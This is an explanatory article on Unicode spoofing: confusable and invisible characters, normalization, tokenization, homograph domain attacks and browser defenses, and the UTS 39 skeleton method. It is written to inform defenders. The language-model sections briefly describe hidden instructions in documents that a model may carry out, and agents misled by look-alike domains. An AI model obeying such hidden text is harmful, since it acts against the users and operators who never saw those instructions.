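# Unicode Spoofing Defenses and Character-Level Attacks on Language Models

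## How people, programs and language models read the same text

Unicode, a standard maintained by the Unicode Consortium, gives a number to every letter, digit, symbol and emoji in general use. Because it covers nearly all of the world's writing systems, it contains many characters that look alike, some that are invisible, and a few that change the order in which nearby characters appear on screen. Since the early 2000s people have used these properties for spoofing, or making one piece of text pass for another, and the makers of browsers, compilers and mail filters have built defenses against it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now read much of the same text, but in a form that neither people nor older programs use, so the older defenses may not protect them.

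### Code points, bytes and glyphs

Computers store text as numbers, and a character encoding specifies which number stands for which character. *General Structure*, the Unicode Consortium's chapter on the design of its standard, sets the range at 1,114,112 numbers, from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal (base 16). Each number is called a code point, and programmers write it with the prefix "U+". For example, U+0061 is the small Latin letter a, and U+0041 is the capital.

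Files hold bytes, which are groups of eight bits, so a further rule has to turn each code point into bytes. On the web that rule is almost always UTF-8, which 98.3% of websites used in July 2024, according to *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a study of how encoding details distort linguists' text collections. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per code point. A capital A takes one, the pound sign two, the euro sign three, and the mathematical double-struck A four. The first 128 code points, which cover unaccented English, keep their single-byte values from ASCII, the older American code. Cyrillic letters take two bytes, so replacing one letter of an English word with a Cyrillic lookalike makes the word one byte longer in the file without making it wider on the screen.

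The shape drawn on the screen is a glyph, and it comes from the font. One character can have several glyphs. For example, an Arabic letter changes form with its position in the word, and the usual italic form of the small Cyrillic letter pe differs between Russia and Serbia. Several characters can also share a glyph, as when a font draws f and i as one joined form. A person looking at a screen sees only the glyph, the last stage of this process, and cannot work back from it to the code point. Most programs work at the earlier stages and never deal with glyphs.

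### Why one appearance can have several encodings

Unicode's designers tried to avoid duplicate characters. For example, French, German and English have different names for the letter Y but share the code point U+0059. Unicode still contains some duplicates, and whether software can undo the duplication depends on why each one exists.

Accented letters commonly have two valid encodings that look the same. The letter é can be stored as the single code point U+00E9, or as a plain e (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301), a mark that attaches to the letter before it. A program that compares the two encodings byte by byte treats them as different strings.

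Other duplicates came from older standards. East Asian encodings had "full-width" Latin letters, as wide as a Chinese character, and some encodings had separate codes for ligatures such as the joined fi. Unicode included these so that software could convert an old file to Unicode and back without loss. The Unicode Consortium calls them compatibility characters.

The lookalike characters that matter most for spoofing exist because Unicode encodes scripts separately. In most fonts the Latin o, the Cyrillic o and the Greek omicron are hard or impossible to tell apart, but each has its own code point because they belong to different scripts and many earlier encodings already distinguished them. Merging characters by shape would also make it harder to convert text to lowercase. For example, three different capital letters look like a D with a bar through it, but their lowercase forms differ. If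 the capitals shared one code point, a program could not tell which lowercase letter to produce. Keeping such letters separate seems like the right choice for a standard meant to store the world's text, but it makes names harder for people to tell apart by eye.

### Confusables, invisible characters and bidirectional controls

An older security report by the Unicode Consortium describes visual spoofing as a similarity in appearance that fools a user into doing something unsafe. The report has not been maintained since 2014, according to the notice that replaced it, the Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report*, and newer standards have superseded parts of it. One of these, the Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), gives the example of "paypal" written in Latin letters and then with the Cyrillic a (U+0430) in place of the Latin one. Strings that look the same or nearly the same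 but have different code points are called confusables. The look-alike characters themselves are also called homoglyphs.

Invisible characters are code points that normally draw nothing. Most have legitimate uses. Readers see the emoji "face with spiral eyes" as one picture, but Di Cristofaro breaks it down into three code points: a face with crossed-out eyes, a zero-width joiner (U+200D) and a dizziness symbol. The joiner makes display software merge the other two into one image. In a username, an invisible character may leave the appearance unchanged but make a program treat it as a different name. The blogger paultendo, in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, mentions the zero-width space and the soft hyphen, which normally shows only at a line break, as characters that can be inserted this way.

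Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but often share a line with numbers or English words, which run from left to right. Unicode stores all text in logical order, roughly the order in which a person types it, and display software rearranges it for the screen. The Unicode Consortium's specification of the rearranging rules (2026) gives an example in which capitals stand for right-to-left letters. The computer's memory holds "car is THE CAR in arabic", and the screen shows "car is RAC EHT in arabic". Arabic readers read the capitalized part from right to left and get the words in their proper order, so the difference between storage and display doesn't mislead them.

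The letters in a text usually determine whether it runs from left to right or from right to left. Where they do not, a writer can add one of twelve invisible controls, for instance to make a part number that mixes English letters, Hebrew letters and digits run from right to left. Under the specification, these controls should affect only display, and software should ignore them when it compares text, finds word boundaries or parses. A compiler therefore processes characters in the order they are stored, while a programmer reads them in the order they are displayed. A control placed where no right-to-left text requires it can make the two orders differ. The Unicode Consortium advises writers to avoid the two "overrides", the strongest of these controls, wherever possible for security reasons.

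### The four normalization forms

Normalization is the standard remedy for duplicate encodings. It rewrites equivalent sequences into one form so that they match in a plain byte comparison. Which sequences match depends on the definition of equivalence, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) gives two. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike, such as the two spellings of é. Compatibility equivalence is weaker, because the sequences represent the same abstract character but may differ in look or behavior, such as a full-width letter and an ordinary one.

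To normalize text, the program first breaks each character into its parts, then sorts any accents on a letter into a fixed order. The forms whose names end in D (for decomposition) stop there, while those ending in C (for composition) then recombine letters and accents into single characters where Unicode has them. A K in the name means the first step also uses the compatibility equivalences.

| Character | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
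|---|---|---|---|---|
| é, in either spelling | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| fi ligature, U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | f, i | f, i |
| Full-width a, U+FF41 | U+FF41 | U+FF41 | U+0061 | U+0061 |
| Cyrillic a, U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 |

All four Unicode normalization forms leave the Cyrillic letter unchanged. Unicode defines neither canonical nor compatibility equivalence between it and the Latin a, because they are letters of different alphabets that look alike. Later versions will not change this, because the Consortium guarantees that a character's decomposition stays fixed once the character is in the standard. Detecting the substitution requires a separate table of look-alikes. The Consortium's method applies this table after NFD to compute a string's skeleton, an internal form used only for comparison. Normalization also leaves zero-width joiners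 and bidirectional controls intact, so it does not prevent the other two kinds of spoofing.

The K forms also merge some characters that readers need to distinguish. They strip the formatting from superscripts, so 2⁵ (32) becomes 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to converting everything to lowercase, which helps with searching but damages a document. A smaller problem is that joining two normalized strings does not always produce a normalized string, because an accent at the start of the second can attach to a letter at the end of the first. A program that assembles a prompt from a question and a retrieved document therefore has to normalize the finished prompt.

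### How a language model receives text

A language model receives text as a list of numbers, not as glyphs or, in most cases, single characters. The list comes from a tokenizer, a separate program that runs before the model does. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects a model, describes the usual design.

Some tokenizers normalize text first, while others leave it unchanged. The tokenizer for XGLM, a multilingual model, applies NFKC, which turns styled and full-width letters into plain ones. It therefore cannot represent the original letters faithfully, and the model cannot reproduce them.

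Next, the tokenizer cuts the text into rough pieces, often at the spaces. GPT-2's tokenizer also splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the BLOOM model's tokenizer does not force this split. In most designs, no token can cross the boundary between two pieces, so even a common pair like "New York" cannot become a single token.

The tokenizer then divides each piece into entries from its vocabulary, a fixed list of strings that an algorithm compiled beforehand from a large body of text, mainly by frequency. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols until the list reaches its intended size. Frequent words become single tokens and rarer ones become several. A vocabulary compiled from web pages may hold the misspelling "teh" as one token because people type it often.

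When a character is missing from the vocabulary, many tokenizers use byte fallback. Their vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, so they can spell out any character by its UTF-8 bytes. Some tokenizers instead substitute a general "unknown" token, which doesn't record which character it replaced. Finally, the tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a vector of values learned in training. The model's own computation starts with these vectors.

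Altıntaş and colleagues use the word "dogs" to show how a vocabulary affects the input a model receives. A tokenizer that splits the word into "dog" and "s" lets the model reuse what it has learned about "dog", whereas one that stores "dogs" whole represents the animal and the plural in a single token. Suppose someone replaces the o with the Cyrillic o, U+043E, and the vocabulary contains "dog", the single Latin letters and the raw bytes, but no Cyrillic. The token numbers below are invented.

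| Stage | "dogs" in Latin letters | "dogs" with a Cyrillic o |
|---|---|---|
| On screen | dogs | looks the same |
| Code points | U+0064 U+006F U+0067 U+0073 | U+0064 U+043E U+0067 U+0073 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 64 6F 67 73 | 64 D0 BE 67 73 |
| After NFKC | unchanged | unchanged |
| Tokens | dog, s | d, byte D0, byte BE, g, s |
| Token numbers | 4512, 82 | 67, 208, 190, 70, 82 |

The two token sequences share only the final "s". In the second, the model doesn't use the vector for "dog" and must instead interpret five tokens that probably seldom appeared together in its training text. It may well succeed, because the rest of the sentence provides clues. A vocabulary that included Cyrillic letters would encode the o as one token instead of two bytes, but "dog" would still be split. Byte-level tokenizers behave differently. The tokenizer of ByT5, a model that works directly on bytes, has only 259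 entries and none for "dog", so the substitution replaces one byte with two and leaves the rest of the word unchanged.

### Which reader has the wrong text

A person, a conventional program and a language model can read the same file in three different ways, even when there is no attacker. Di Cristofaro took the sentence "No matter what, love is love!", added emoji and wrote one "love" in look-alike letters. Counted by hand, the result has eight tokens. Of three programs that linguists use to count words, one counted nine and the other two counted thirteen.

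Spoofing deliberately exploits a disagreement between two readers of the same text, and cases differ in which readers disagree and which one is deceived. A look-alike web address deceives a person, who believes it belongs to another site, while the browser correctly opens the site it names. A look-alike letter in an abusive word deceives a comment filter, which finds no match even though people can still read the word easily. Hidden instructions to a language model are harder to classify. The model receives what the file contains, and the first to be deceived is the person who looked at the document, saw nothing odd and passed it on. The model may then carry out instructions that the person didn't know were there.

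The choice of defense depends on which reader the attack deceives. A visible warning can help a person, but it has no effect on a filter that compares code points. Normalizing the input may fix the filter's comparison, though only for characters that Unicode treats as equivalent, and it doesn't change what the person sees.

### Identifiers and free text

Most of the older defenses protect identifiers, which are short strings that each name one thing, such as a domain name, a username or a variable in a program. The Unicode Consortium recommends a restricted set of characters for them, and points out that excluding a character from identifiers does not affect its use in ordinary documents. The restriction does little harm because an identifier does not have to express everything that a language can. Whoever runs the naming system can refuse a doubtful name and ask for another. A program can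 often also check whether a new name looks too much like one on a list of existing names.

Ordinary writing in any language can legitimately mix scripts, for example to quote a foreign name, or contain a zero-width joiner as part of an emoji. There is also no register of approved sentences to compare it with.

An email address with a display name contains both kinds of text, and the Unicode Consortium treats them differently. Its security profile requires the part of the address before the @ sign to be in NFKC, stay within a chosen limit on mixing scripts, and contain no bidirectional controls. The display name only has to be in NFC, and it can mix scripts, symbols and emoji. The profile still bars most bidirectional controls there, because they could reorder characters outside the name, and allows no more than four accents in a row. Prompts, web pages and documents are much more like the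 display name than the address, but they contain many addresses, file names and other identifiers that a model may later use.

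## Look-alike domain names and the response of browsers and registries

The older defenses are best suited to domain names, because three parties can stop a look-alike: the engineers who decide which characters a name may contain, the registry that sells the name, and the browser that displays it. Part of the history is a dispute over which of them should be responsible for stopping look-alikes.

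### How look-alike addresses became possible

Domain names could originally contain little besides unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens. Internationalized domain names, or IDNs, allow other alphabets without changes to the servers that look names up. The browser converts each dot-separated label that contains other characters into ASCII, using an encoding called Punycode and the prefix "xn--". *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, the policy of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, gives the example of öbb.at, which becomes xn--bb-eka.at. Two look-alike names have different Punycode forms, so servers treat them as different names, but people can confuse them because the address bar usually shows the readable form.

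Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, two computer scientists at the Technion in Israel, described the danger in *The Homograph Attack* (2002), before the standard was finished. They began with an earlier hoax, in which someone copied the look of Bloomberg's news site to announce a false takeover of a company called PairGain. Its shares jumped 31% and then fell steeply. The link to the fake page showed only a numerical address, which a careful reader could have noticed. With Russian letters, the hoaxer could have used a name that looked exactly like bloomberg.com. To demonstrate this, they registered "microsoft.com" with the Russian letters that look like c and o. At the time, most browsers needed an add-on to open it.

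By 2005 several browsers supported IDNs without a defense against look-alike names. That January Eric Johanson, a security researcher with the Shmoo Group, set up a fake "paypal.com" with a Cyrillic a and reported it to browser makers. His public advisory, *The state of homograph attacks* (2005), listed Firefox 1.0, Safari 1.2.5 and Opera 7.54 among the affected browsers. Encryption certificates gave no protection, because most browsers compared the certificate with the Punycode form of the name, which matched. Internet Explorer was unaffected only because it did not yet support IDNs.

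*Protect against homograph attacks (spoofing using punycode IDNs)*, Mozilla's bug report for Firefox, records the discussion that followed. Johanson wanted a warning whenever a name used Punycode. A developer at Opera replied that this would "be maddening for Chinese and Japanese websurfers" and would irritate many Europeans too, and that the sellers of domain names should refuse bad combinations instead. Mozilla offered a setting to turn IDNs off, but users soon found that it did not work. One participant pointed out that someone had registered look-alikes of Amazon, Microsoft and PayPal on January 8, before Johanson's report.

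### Which characters a name may contain

The standard for these names is IDNA (Internationalizing Domain Names in Applications). Under its first version, IDNA2003, software put each label in lowercase, applied NFKC and deleted some invisible characters before encoding it. A name typed in full-width letters therefore led to the same site as the ordinary name. The later version, IDNA2008, instead derives a list of permitted characters from Unicode's data. It generally allows letters and digits and excludes most symbols and punctuation. Some languages need the zero-width joiner and non-joiner for correct spelling, so IDNA2008 allows them, but only in certain contexts.

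The two versions treat four characters differently: the German ß, the Greek final sigma and the two zero-width joining characters. IDNA2003 replaced or deleted them, while IDNA2008 can keep them, so the same typed name could lead to two different sites. Chromium's developers responded by always displaying the Punycode form of a label that contains one of the four.

Restricting the characters removes a large share of the possible look-alikes, but not the ones most useful to attackers. In the 2005 discussion at Mozilla, a participant counted 2,661 look-alike pairs across scripts in Unicode's data. Leaving out blocks of characters that no domain name was likely to need cut the count to 462. The Cyrillic a has to stay, because Russian names need it. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher had already noted that the letters in their fake Microsoft address were all legitimate, although the designers of the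 new system had banned the many variants of the hyphen.

The mark that lengthens a vowel in Japanese looks like a dash, and a bug reporter found that Firefox displayed it normally in front of "google.com". According to Mozilla's *Adopt chromium idn_spoof_checker rules*, IDNA2008 has to allow the mark because ordinary Japanese words contain it. Firefox adopted Chrome's compromise, which displays the mark normally among Japanese characters but shows the domain in Punycode when the mark is next to Latin ones. Firefox also took over many of Chrome's test cases.

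### What a registry can refuse

A registry runs a top-level domain, such as .com or Norway's .no, and decides which names people can register under it. Many registries publish tables of the characters they accept. In 2005 the published tables for Greek, Hebrew and Arabic contained no Latin letters, so a registry that followed one of them could not sell a name that mixed Latin letters with that script.

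A registry can also treat certain characters as variants of each other. Once someone owns a name, the registry either blocks every variant or reserves the variants for the same owner, which registries call bundling. RFC 7940, an internet standard from 2016, defines a common file format for these policies, known as Label Generation Rules. Each file lists the permitted code points, the variants of each, and any conditions that a whole label must meet. Software can use the file to check whether a new application collides with an existing name.

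A registry's refusal to register a deceptive name is the strongest of the defenses, because no browser or mail program then has to recognize the name. But it depends on every registry taking part, and .com did not block look-alikes written entirely in another alphabet. Accented letters left another gap. *ShamFinder* (2019), a paper on detecting look-alike domains automatically, describes a study by Le Pochat and colleagues, who generated 15,276 names that the owners of brands with accented letters would probably want. In 2019, 43% of them were still available, so nobody had reserved those names for the brands, though this is not evidence of abuse.

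Registries also control only the label they sell. The owner of a domain can put any label in front of it. Mozilla's developers raised the case of blogspot.com, where a hosting company rather than a registry assigns the subdomains.

### What the browser displays

Browsers cannot stop anyone from registering a look-alike domain name, but they can choose how to display it. If a label looks suspicious, the browser still opens the site but shows the label in its encoded "xn--" form, which users are unlikely to mistake for a bank's name.

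Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* explains that Firefox at first displayed IDNs in readable form only under top-level domains whose anti-spoofing policies Mozilla had checked. This protected users well, but IDNs did not display properly where the registry had not applied or did not qualify, and hundreds of new top-level domains were about to open. In 2012 Mozilla added a rule for top-level domains it had not approved, under which Firefox displayed a label normally only if all its characters came from one script or from a short list of combinations, such as Latin with Japanese. Firefox also kept its list of approved domains, and Mozilla later received a report that a copy of its own add-ons address, partly in Cyrillic, displayed normally under .org because Firefox trusted that registry. The same letters under .ru appeared in Punycode.

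The script rule stops Johanson's PayPal address, which mixes Latin and Cyrillic, but not a name written wholly in Cyrillic letters that look Latin. Zheng (2017) demonstrated this in *Phishing with Unicode Domains* by buying a domain that Chrome, Firefox and Opera all displayed as "apple.com". Safari was not affected. Chromium's developers had already turned off Chrome's general check for such names because it would have blocked legitimate ones such as "bücher", the German word for books.

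Zheng reported the problem to both browser makers on January 20, 2017, and they came to opposite conclusions. Chrome's developers fixed it within about two months, using a narrower check than the one they had dropped. Chrome would show Punycode if every Cyrillic letter in a label belonged to a set of 22 look-alikes and the top-level domain was in Latin letters. A Chromium developer counted about 2,800 affected names among roughly a million IDNs under .com, or 0.3%.

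Firefox declined to add the same check. In the debate in Mozilla's *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, Gervase Markham, who had set Firefox's policy, pointed out that some responsible registries already bundled look-alikes, so the check would harm people who had bought Cyrillic names in good faith. He also argued that it would make Cyrillic a second-class script, since Latin names would face no such test. He had never seen anyone lose anything of value to this kind of spoof, and thought that phishers made enough money without it. One colleague objected that registries had not shown themselves competent and had no control over subdomains anyway. Others hoped that Safe Browsing, Google's list of known dangerous sites, could catch the malicious names. The Chromium developer answered that an attacker could register a name and use it against one person within a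 few hours, before it appeared on any list.

I think the later record favors Chrome's choice.

Firefox has since moved toward it. In August 2024 a beta version still displayed Zheng's domain as Apple's, according to Mozilla's *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working*, but a developer said a fix was coming. Firefox 132 then began to show Punycode for Thai names that look Latin, except in Thai domains. A participant in the 2005 discussion had judged Thai too unlike Latin to cause any confusion. The code for the Firefox 132 change also contains a set of Cyrillic look-alikes.

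Chrome's current policy applies about a dozen tests to each label. The table shows how some of them work out.

| Name | Chrome displays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "apple.com" with one Cyrillic letter | xn--pple-43d.com | Latin and Cyrillic may not mix |
| "apple.com" with "apple" wholly in Cyrillic | xn--80ak6aa92e.com | Every letter looks Latin, and .com is not a Cyrillic domain |
| "google.com" with an accented e | Punycode | Without the accent, it matches a leading site |

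The last test compares the name's skeleton with those of the most popular domains. Chrome also blocks some pages with a full-screen warning if the name has the same skeleton as one of the top 500 domains or a site the user has recently spent time on. It skips the warning for sites the user already visits regularly. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher had proposed much the same defense in 2002, with a map of identical-looking letters, a search for collisions and a warning.

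Other rules allow a letter only under the domains of places that use it. Firefox accepts the letter ə only under Azerbaijan's .az, and the Icelandic letters eth and thorn only under .is and .fo. A Firefox developer conceded that a similar rule would not work for the dotless ı, because Turkic languages need it under general domains such as .com. Browsers' lists of restricted letters are still growing. In February 2026, *Punycode encode U+0138 in the host of a displayed URL* added one letter to the list in WebKit, the engine inside Safari.

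### What measurements found

The earliest measurement suggested that look-alike domain names were mostly a potential danger. Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006), in *Cutting through the Confusion*, recorded the web traffic of the computer science department at the University of Washington for nine days. During that time, 828 client machines requested pages from 3,425 domain names. For each name, they generated look-alikes with up to three substituted characters and checked whether anyone had registered them.

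They found 399 registered look-alikes, which imitated 298 of the sites, but none of the 828 clients visited one. Most of the look-alikes showed advertisements. The few that copied the real site were parodies or warnings about this attack, and none prompted visitors for sensitive information. Only 12% used characters from outside the Latin alphabet. The rest relied on resemblances between Latin characters, such as a capital I and a lowercase l, which no IDN rule addresses.

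People in a computer science department are probably harder to fool than most, and nine days is a short time to observe a rare event. Even if the clients had been a random sample, zero visits among 828 would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 280. The study also predates IDN support in Internet Explorer, and Holgers and colleagues expected such attacks to grow as support spread.

In *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) ran more than 9,000 test names through five desktop and two mobile browsers, in versions released from January 2015 to April 2020, and recorded what each displayed. Every browser let some look-alikes through, and Chrome had gone back to allowing some names that it had previously caught. In a user study, the names that got past the browsers were still highly deceptive.

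The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues measured what an attacker could do, while Holgers and colleagues measured what had happened to one group of users. Neither study shows how many people the browser rules have protected, which would require knowing how many attacks the rules deterred. The 2021 figures also predate Firefox's newer checks, so they do not describe today's browsers.

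### Why it worked as far as it did, and whether a prompt is similar

Like other identifiers, domain names are short, someone can refuse them, and there is a list of names worth protecting. Text sent to a language model has these advantages only in part.

Short domain names can be checked thoroughly. Holgers and colleagues could test all 3,456 possible look-alikes of paypal.com and all 48,552 of microsoft.com, but a longer string in their paper had more than 32 trillion. Comparing skeletons avoids this enumeration, so mixed scripts are a bigger problem than computing time for longer text, because free text often mixes scripts for innocent reasons. Checking each word for mixed scripts would help, since few ordinary words combine Latin and Cyrillic letters. However, this check would miss a word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, and some real Russian words are also made up entirely of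 those letters.

Browsers and registries could refuse domain names without doing much harm. Even the owners of the 2,800 affected .com names lost only a readable address, and their sites still worked. A chatbot operator can also reject a prompt, but a user who needs to ask about a Russian contract cannot choose a different contract. Anyone can publish a web page without a registry's approval, so the operator of an AI agent that retrieves one can only reject the page or alter its text before it reaches the model.

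A fairly short list of protected names covers much of the risk because attackers concentrate on famous targets. In the 2006 study, 80% of the look-alikes with non-Latin characters imitated the most popular 30% of sites. A filter that searches prompts for particular banned phrases already has such a list and could compare skeletons against it. No such list can be made for hidden instructions, because they can use any wording.

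Links inside a prompt or web page still contain domain names, so look-alike attacks still apply. But Punycode in the address bar and full-screen warnings are meant for a person, and an agent that opens links through a program may never encounter either. Exact comparison of domain names doesn't rely on a person seeing a warning. A password manager fills in a password only on the domain where the user saved it, however similar another domain looks. An agent that sends credentials only to domains on a fixed list, matched character by character, should get the same protection, even if the model mistakes a look-alike for the real domain.

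## The Unicode standard for detecting confusable strings

Chrome uses skeletons to compare new domain names with popular ones. Unicode Technical Standard 39 (UTS 39), *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, defines how to compute them. The Unicode Consortium published the current version, 18.0.0, on August 27, 2026. A program can use the standard's methods to check whether people might confuse two strings, or whether a single string contains a suspicious mix of scripts. A language-model system can do both, but it often has no second string for the comparison.

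### Computing a skeleton

A program computes a string's internal skeleton in four steps. It first converts the string to NFD, which splits accented letters into letter and accent. It then removes "default-ignorable" characters, a Unicode category that covers zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and most other invisible characters. Next it replaces each remaining character with its prototype from the Consortium's confusables table, which is the character or sequence that represents everything of that shape. Characters with no entry in the table stay the same. Finally, the program applies NFD again, because the replacements can add new accents or leave accents in the wrong order.

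The standard's example compares "paypal" in Latin letters with the same word spelled with the Cyrillic a (U+0430). All four steps leave the Latin word unchanged. In the other word, the first two steps change nothing because the Cyrillic a has no accent and is visible. The third step replaces it with its prototype, the Latin a (U+0061), and the fourth changes nothing. Both skeletons are the Latin string "paypal", so the two words are confusable.

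If someone puts an invisible character into a name, such as a zero-width space inside "admin", the second step deletes it before the lookup. paultendo's threat model lists this example as a case that the confusables table misses, which is true of programs that only look characters up in the table and skip the rest of the procedure.

A prototype can be longer than the character it replaces. The ligature œ becomes o and e, and m becomes r and n, since "rn" looks like "m" in many fonts. The skeleton of "admin" is therefore "adrnin". The comparison still works as long as the program converts the other name in the same way. The table cannot handle two sequences that look alike as a whole but not character by character. For example, people can type the Tamil word *shri* with either of two first letters that normally look different, but the resulting words look identical on some very common platforms.

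The table has entries for 6,565 characters, by paultendo's count. Contributors ran programs over many fonts to find characters with the same shape, and native speakers of various languages added more. The Consortium then dropped the pairs that always looked different at common sizes, judging mainly by the fonts that operating systems use in their menus and windows. The compilers focused on characters that identifiers may contain, and the Consortium acknowledges that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention.

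### Right-to-left strings

The internal skeleton keeps characters in stored order, so it can miss that two strings with Hebrew or Arabic letters look the same on screen. For such text the standard defines a bidirectional skeleton. To compute it, a program arranges the characters in display order, puts each accent back after its letter, and swaps brackets and similar signs for their mirror images where display software would. It then computes the internal skeleton of the result.

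The standard's example uses two short strings that contain the Hebrew letter shin with a dot:

| Stage | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| Stored order | Latin A, 1, <, dotted shin | Greek Alpha, dotted shin, >, 1 |
| Screen order | Latin A, 1, <, dotted shin | Greek Alpha, 1, >, dotted shin |
| After mirroring | Latin A, 1, <, dotted shin | Greek Alpha, 1, <, dotted shin |
| Skeleton | A, l, <, shin, dot | A, l, <, shin, dot |

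The two strings look alike and have the same skeleton in a left-to-right paragraph, but not in a right-to-left one. A program uses the left-to-right direction if it has no information about where a name will appear. The reordering takes extra time, but a program can skip it for ordinary Latin or Cyrillic names.

### Checking the scripts in one string

A program can also check whether a single string mixes scripts. Unicode's data list the scripts in which each character is used, and a string is mixed-script if its characters have no script in common. Digits and most punctuation belong to every script, so they never make a string mixed-script. The Consortium also treats Japanese, Korean and some forms of Chinese writing as single scripts, because they normally combine several.

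| String | Scripts in common | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Circle" in Latin letters | Latin, Chinese with Latin | single-script |
| "Circle" in Cyrillic look-alikes | Cyrillic | single-script |
| "Circle" with three Cyrillic letters | none | mixed-script |
| "Circ1e" with the digit 1 | Latin, Chinese with Latin | single-script |
| "Circle" in mathematical sans-serif letters | all | single-script |
| ねガ, from the two Japanese syllabaries | Japanese | single-script |

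Three of the strings that pass imitate the first. Comparing skeletons would expose the one with the digit, because the prototype of 1 is the letter l. The mathematical letters are outside the Consortium's recommended character set for identifiers, which excludes every character that NFKC would change. A separate check looks for digits from more than one number system. The Bengali digit four looks like an 8, so a spoof could use it to change an amount as well as a name.

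The standard combines the script test with the permitted character set in six restriction levels:

| Level | What an identifier may contain |
|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-only | ASCII characters |
| 2. Single script | Any one script |
| 3. Highly restrictive | Also Latin combined with Japanese, Korean or Chinese (with its Bopomofo phonetic letters) |
| 4. Moderately restrictive | Also Latin with one other script in everyday use, except Cyrillic and Greek |
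| 5. Minimally restrictive | Any mixture of scripts, such as "Toys-Я-Us" |
| 6. Unrestricted | Also characters outside the permitted set |

Restriction level 4 allows Latin to be mixed with Thai or Arabic but not with Cyrillic or Greek, presumably because those two share so many letter shapes with Latin. The operator of a naming system chooses the level. A strict level would reject "Toys-Я-Us", even though its owner mixes alphabets on purpose and deceives nobody.

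### Spoofs that stay within one script

The standard's main example of a spoof that the script test misses is "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters. The string is probably a spoofing attempt, but it qualifies as level 2 because it uses only one script.

The standard names three relations between confusable strings. "Scope" in Latin and "scope" in Cyrillic are whole-script confusables, because each string uses a single script and they have none in common. The two versions of "paypal" are mixed-script confusables, because one of them combines Latin with Cyrillic. Single-script confusables share a script, as do the two ways of encoding the Croatian word *ljeto* ("summer"), which can begin with either Unicode's single character for lj or two separate letters.

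If "scope" is on a list of protected names, comparing skeletons detects the Cyrillic version. For cases without a list, the standard defines a search for whole-script confusables. The program considers every string confusable with the input, discards those that share a script with it, and checks whether any single-script string remains.

This search works in both directions. It flags the Cyrillic imitation of "scope" because the Latin word exists, but it also wrongly flags the ordinary English word because a Cyrillic imitation could exist. It flags "space" for the same reason. The Consortium warns that the search is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings, and advises programs to consider context. Chrome, for example, considers the ending of a domain name, but for a word in a document the only context is the surrounding words.

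### Transitivity and changing data

Skeletons also produce false alarms because confusability in the standard is transitive. If one character looks like a second and the second looks like a third, the first and third get the same prototype, even if no one would confuse them. Turkish dotless ı and ordinary i are easy to tell apart, but they look the same under an acute accent, so the table maps both to the same prototype everywhere.

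The Consortium considered a graded measure of similarity but rejected it because it would take much more computation and more data. Because the standard treats confusability as transitive, a site with a million user names can store one skeleton for each and find a collision with a single lookup. A graded measure might require comparing a new name with all million.

Those stored skeletons go out of date when the Consortium revises the table. In *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026), its technical committee ordered several additions, including an Arabic letter paired with a mathematical symbol and various pairs of Chinese characters. A later Consortium list of action items adds more Chinese pairs. One Consortium working-group report also has an item on wrong data for the single-character forms of dž, and another lists entries to remove or correct because they are not in NFD. An entry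 for a composed character would never take effect, because the program splits that character before consulting the table.

A site therefore has to recompute its stored skeletons whenever it updates its Unicode data, and two systems can exchange skeletons only if they use the same version. Before version 7.0, computing the skeleton of a skeleton sometimes gave a different result. paultendo recounts a 2013 incident at Spotify involving the same kind of inconsistency in a different conversion. After a software upgrade, Spotify's function for standardizing user names turned a name in unusual raised capitals into "BIGBIRD" on the first pass and "bigbird" on the second. An attacker who registered such a name and asked for a password reset could take over the account of the real bigbird.

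Version 18.0 changed little. In *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), the Consortium mentions only a clearer use of the term "nonspacing mark", which concerns a check for improbable stacks of accents, and the removal of outdated text. According to the meeting minutes, one deleted sentence had advised converting identifiers to a uniform case. The new version also narrows the contexts in which an identifier may contain a zero-width non-joiner. The changes to the skeleton came earlier. The Consortium announced better handling of default-ignorable characters in *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023), and new definitions of "skeleton" and "confusable" in its notice for the 2024 version.

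### Thirty-one characters on which the table and NFKC disagree

Many systems apply NFKC to names before they store them. A developer who then adds confusable detection has two tables that rewrite characters, and they don't always agree. In February 2026 paultendo, writing as Paul Wood, reported 31 conflicts, which appear in the Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026). His post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* gives the full list with some corrections:

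| Characters | Number | Confusables table | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ), common in 18th-century printing | 1 | f | s |
| Styled forms of capital I, including the Roman numeral one | 16 | l | I |
| Styled forms of the digit 0 | 7 | O | 0 |
| Styled forms of the digit 1 | 7 | l | 1 |

The two tables answer different questions. The long s looks like an f, but it is a form of s.

Suppose someone registers "ſteve", with a long s, when another user is already named "steve". If the program applies NFKC first, the new name becomes "steve" and collides with the existing one. The standard instead applies NFD, which leaves the long s unchanged, and the lookup then maps it to f. The resulting skeleton, "fteve", doesn't match "steve".

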